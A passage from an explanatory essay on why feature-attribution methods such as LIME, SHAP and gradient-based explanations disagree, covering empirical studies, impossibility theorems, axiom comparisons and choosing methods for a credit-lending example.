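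| Rank agreement | Feature and position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Feature and direction | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Feature, position and direction | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | The overall order | 0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | The order of each pair | 0.67 |

The same two explanations agree perfectly or on only a third of the features, depending on the measure.

The researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. They tested the methods on data about 4,937 COMPAS defendants and 1,000 German credit applicants, and on news articles and photographs. They increased the sample sizes until the explanations stabilized, and for COMPAS they calculated Kernel SHAP from all 128 subsets of its seven features. Sampling noise therefore accounts for little of the disagreement between methods.

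For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. Agreement on the top five features was somewhat higher, but the data have only seven features, so two random sets of five would share 71% of their features on average. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which have 20 features. On news text, signed rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

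LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored the same ready-made image regions, agreed far better on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Sarpong and Commey say the study found a median rank correlation below 0.5, but Krishna and colleagues give no overall median, and a single figure would hide these differences.

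### What practitioners do about it

In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies each compared five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of their answers, they judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the paper's main text, the examples showed various levels of agreement, but according to its appendix, the researchers picked, for each pair of methods, the defendant on whom the two rankings agreed most. If the appendix is right, the methods would disagree more on typical defendants.

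Participants chose Kernel SHAP's explanation in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. Their reasons for preferring a method included its theory or how recent its paper was (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons is evidence that an explanation accurately reflects the model.

The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses showed practitioners using arbitrary rules or not knowing how to resolve disagreements between methods. It comes from the 14 participants who said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method; five had no solution; and two used other measures, such as fidelity. The interviews also had few participants, although Elangovan and Ting attribute the interview result to a "large practitioner study". The measured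 disagreement between methods is much stronger evidence than either survey.

### Newer comparisons

*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) again compares methods on German credit data. Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP had the same top ten features, with seven in the same positions. LIME's top ten included six of these. Two random lists of ten would share five on average if the data had their usual 20 features. LIME had the best stability score (0.00, against 0.03 for SHAP), but SHAP had the best consistency score (0.45, against 1.18 for LIME). Lower scores are better on both measures.

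*XALIGN* (2026) also finds that Tree SHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME sometimes disagree about the size or direction of a feature's effect. It treats agreement between them as a practical sign of a robust explanation. Agreement is a reasonable first check, but Kernel SHAP and LIME can share a fault because both run the model on unrealistic altered inputs.

A ranking can also be unstable within one method. Hwang and colleagues found that repeated SHAP runs could give similar values but rank the features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Across 50 models trained on breast cancer data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, so their order was close to random. A fact sheet that ranked one above the other would be reporting the result of a single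 training run.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. A lender would then face fewer conflicting explanations, but the training changes the model, and explanations that agree could still be wrong.

### Eight methods, different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a theory of why methods disagree. They show that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and the four gradient-based ones, all fit a simple model $g$ to the complex model $f$ around an input $x_0$:

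$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple models allowed, usually linear ones. The neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$ determines how the method alters the input, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The methods differ only in $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$.

This accounts for some of the patterns in the disagreement study. SmoothGrad approaches plain gradients as its noise shrinks to zero, and Integrated Gradients approaches Gradient × Input as its path shrinks towards the input. These were the two pairs that Krishna and colleagues found in consistently strong agreement.

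LIME and Kernel SHAP use the same measure of error but different neighbourhoods. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, while Kernel SHAP gives more weight to copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features. With twelve features, Kernel SHAP gives a copy that keeps one feature 252 times the weight of a copy that keeps six.

Suppose a lender approves an applicant (output 1) only if she meets three conditions, and she meets all three. If LIME's neighbourhood is so narrow that it includes only copies of the applicant that miss at most one condition, LIME gives each condition a score of 1. SHAP, with a baseline that meets none of the conditions, gives each one a score of one third.

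| Conditions met | Model | Narrow LIME surrogate | SHAP surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.00 |

LIME gives exactly the right effect for losing one condition but is badly wrong about losing all three. SHAP is correct when no conditions or all three are lost, but wrong when only one or two are.

Han and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general and call the result a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the worst error, over all inputs, of the best simple model. Any explanation, however accurate in one neighbourhood, has a worst error of at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ in another. For the three-condition lender, every linear explanation is off by at least a third for some combination of conditions.

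The theorem guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but that neighbourhood may contain only applicants the lender will never see. It guarantees nothing useful when $f$ is simple enough to belong to $\mathcal{G}$, because $d$ is then zero. It also does not make all methods equally good for a given purpose, since one explanation can be best once a lender has specified the neighbourhood and the measure of error.

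To choose a method, Han and colleagues suggest checking whether it recovers a model that is already simple. In the earlier example, where risk falls by 0.4 percentage points for every $1,000 of income, a gradient gives this rate directly. SHAP gives income a score of 4 points, and a reader can work out the rate from that only by also knowing how far the applicant's income is from the average. A developer who wants the rate should prefer the gradient, but an applicant asking why her risk is above average may prefer SHAP's score.

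### When scores are no better than guessing

A second theoretical result, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), applies to methods that are complete (the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores), such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The paper proves that for moderately rich classes of model, such as neural networks, people using these scores to infer how a model behaves can do no better than random guessing.

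An invented example with income as the only feature shows how this can happen. The average predicted risk is 20%, and an applicant's is 30%. SHAP scores must add up to the difference, so income gets +10 points. A slightly higher income would lower her predicted risk in one possible model but raise it in another with the same average and the same prediction for her. The score is +10 in both, so if the two models are equally likely, she can only guess whether a raise would help.

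Running the model once with a slightly higher income would answer the question. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that, once people have defined their task, running the model repeatedly can outperform many complicated attribution methods.

The example depends on a model whose behaviour can change near the applicant while its average prediction stays the same. A logistic regression cannot do this, because a higher income always moves the risk in the same direction. The theorem is therefore no reason to dismiss SHAP scores for the simple model that refused Loan 1. It also does not cover LIME in general, whose scores need not add up, or permutation importance, which does not explain individual predictions.

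Sarpong and Commey instead describe the result as proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of desirable properties, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. But two methods could agree perfectly and both be useless for answering the applicant's question.

Other theoretical work supports the need for assumptions about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how many possible models an explanation rules out beyond those the prediction already rules out, and shows that common explanations are uninformative without assumptions about how simple or robust the model is. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features instead. For example, a lender could score the loan amount and the instalment together.

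### An axiom table and a reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey compare attribution methods by their mathematical properties, or axioms. Their table covers nine axioms, including these six:

| Property | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Tree SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline | Conditional | Yes | Yes |
| A feature the model ignores scores zero | Conditional | Yes | Yes |
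| Models with equal outputs get equal scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interchangeable features get equal scores | No | Yes | Yes |
| A feature's score never falls when its contribution grows | No | Conditional | Yes |
| Scores change without jumps as the input changes | Yes | Conditional | Conditional |

"Conditional" means that the property depends on the settings or version. For example, LIME's scores add up only if it uses Kernel SHAP's weights.

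The entries describe idealised methods, and some don't hold for common software. LIME's scores can jump when an applicant's income crosses the edge of a bin. The third row is doubtful for one version of Tree SHAP, which estimates missing features from the training data at each branch. Suppose a lender approves applicants only if features A and B are both high. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 have both high, 100 have only A high, 100 have only B high, and 400 have neither. One tree checks A first and another checks B first, but they make identical decisions. For an applicant with both high, this version assigns 0.45 to A and 0.15 to B with the first tree, and the reverse with the second. The version that fills in missing features from a reference data set gives the same scores for both trees.

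Sarpong and Commey also propose a checklist for studies that report attributions:

- R1: the model and the output explained, such as a probability or a decision
- R2: what counts as a feature, and any changes made to the scores for display
- R3: the baseline
- R4: how the method treats missing features or alters the input
- R5: the path or sampling plan
- R6: which axioms hold
- R7: approximation error, number of samples and random seeds
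- R8: the results of randomisation tests
- R9: at least one measure of soundness and one of stability
- R10: known failures that could affect this case

A fact sheet describes a method, while this checklist describes one use of it. For Loan 1, R3 would show that the conflicting explanations used different baselines. But the checklist doesn't cover whether she can understand the explanation or act on it.

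Sarpong and Commey's own example, Tree SHAP on a credit model with 14 features, shows how easily an author can leave something out. Under R9, it gives a measure of soundness but not of stability. Under R7, it reports no sampling error, although the scores could change if the baseline used a different set of 1,000 reference samples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which compares SHAP and LIME, is a better example of reproducibility. It lists the software versions and three commands that reproduce all its results. The experiment itself takes 62 minutes on 12 processor cores.

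When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then that they use the same baseline and treatment of missing features, and then that neither has a large approximation error. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks. By this standard, much of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues measured arises because the methods measure different things. This is still a problem for practitioners, who have to decide which of those things they want to measure.

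### Why one total score misleads

Adding up scores for the entries can hide trade-offs between methods. If method A scores 0.90 for soundness and 0.60 for stability, while method B scores 0.70 and 0.95, B has the higher total even though A scores higher for soundness.

| Weight on soundness | Weight on stability | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.825 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.775 |

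B ranks above A with equal weights, but the order reverses when the weight on soundness exceeds about 0.64. No experiment on the methods can establish the right weight.

The totals also depend on the formulas behind the scores, so people who agree on the weights can still rank the methods differently. Suppose the stability scores are the average share of features that two runs have in common, and that every pair of a method's runs overlaps equally. Scoring the same runs with the Jaccard index instead gives 0.43 for A and 0.90 for B. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the totals become 0.759 for A and 0.761 for B, so B now wins narrowly although neither method has changed.

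Adding scores also lets a strength make up for a disqualifying weakness. The program that gives every applicant the same explanation would score 1 for stability and 0.2 for soundness. With each score weighted by half, its total would be 0.60, higher than the total for a method that scores 0.55 on both.

Counting the ticks in the axiom table would be no better, because the axioms overlap. Tree SHAP satisfies eight of the nine unconditionally, and LIME satisfies four. But if the scores add up to the change in the prediction from the baseline, a feature that is the only difference from the baseline must get a nonzero score whenever the prediction changes. The table lists this as a separate axiom, so counting both would credit SHAP twice for much the same property.

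Large comparisons have similar problems. Elangovan and Ting cite LATEC, a benchmark that tested 17 methods with 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations, where conflicts between the metrics made the rankings unreliable.

A lender can still use a fact sheet to choose without a total, by rejecting any method that fails its requirements. A lender that requires a soundness of at least 0.80 can reject B, and one that requires a stability of at least 0.90 can reject A. A lender that requires both needs another method or a simpler model. A ranking would not show this, because it would still put one method first.

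Empty entries also show a lender which tests it still has to run. If one method is at least as good as another on every requirement that matters, the lender can prefer it without weighting the requirements.

### Matching methods to people's needs

Vermeire and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing an explanation method. Researchers fill in an "ID card" for each method, covering the models and data the method works with, what explanations it produces and how, and how to use it. A data scientist then interviews the people who need explanations and fills in a second card, covering the decision at stake, the person's background, what they want to know, and any constraints, such as privacy.

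The expert who matches the two cards records the reasons for the choice and its remaining risks. The choice depends largely on the expert's judgement. Vermeire and colleagues offer no fixed table for converting needs into methods, because a need can depend on several properties, each of which can also serve other needs. They had refined the needs card on actual cases but had not yet tested whether the matching led to better choices.

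For the lender, the procedure might give results like these:

| Person and question | Unsuitable | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant: what could I change to get approved? | All three methods | A counterfactual limited to things she can change |
| Loan officer: what made this risk higher than average? | Permutation importance | SHAP, with the average applicant as the baseline |
| Developer: which columns does the model's accuracy depend on? | A single LIME or SHAP explanation | Permutation importance, shuffling duplicate columns together |
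| Auditor: would this decision change if only the applicant's age changed? | All three methods | Running the model again with a different age |

The developer would need a further test before deleting a column, because permutation importance describes the existing model, and a retrained one might perform well without that column. The auditor's test can show that the model uses age directly, but if the model instead relies on the length of an applicant's credit history, changing only her age would not change the decision.
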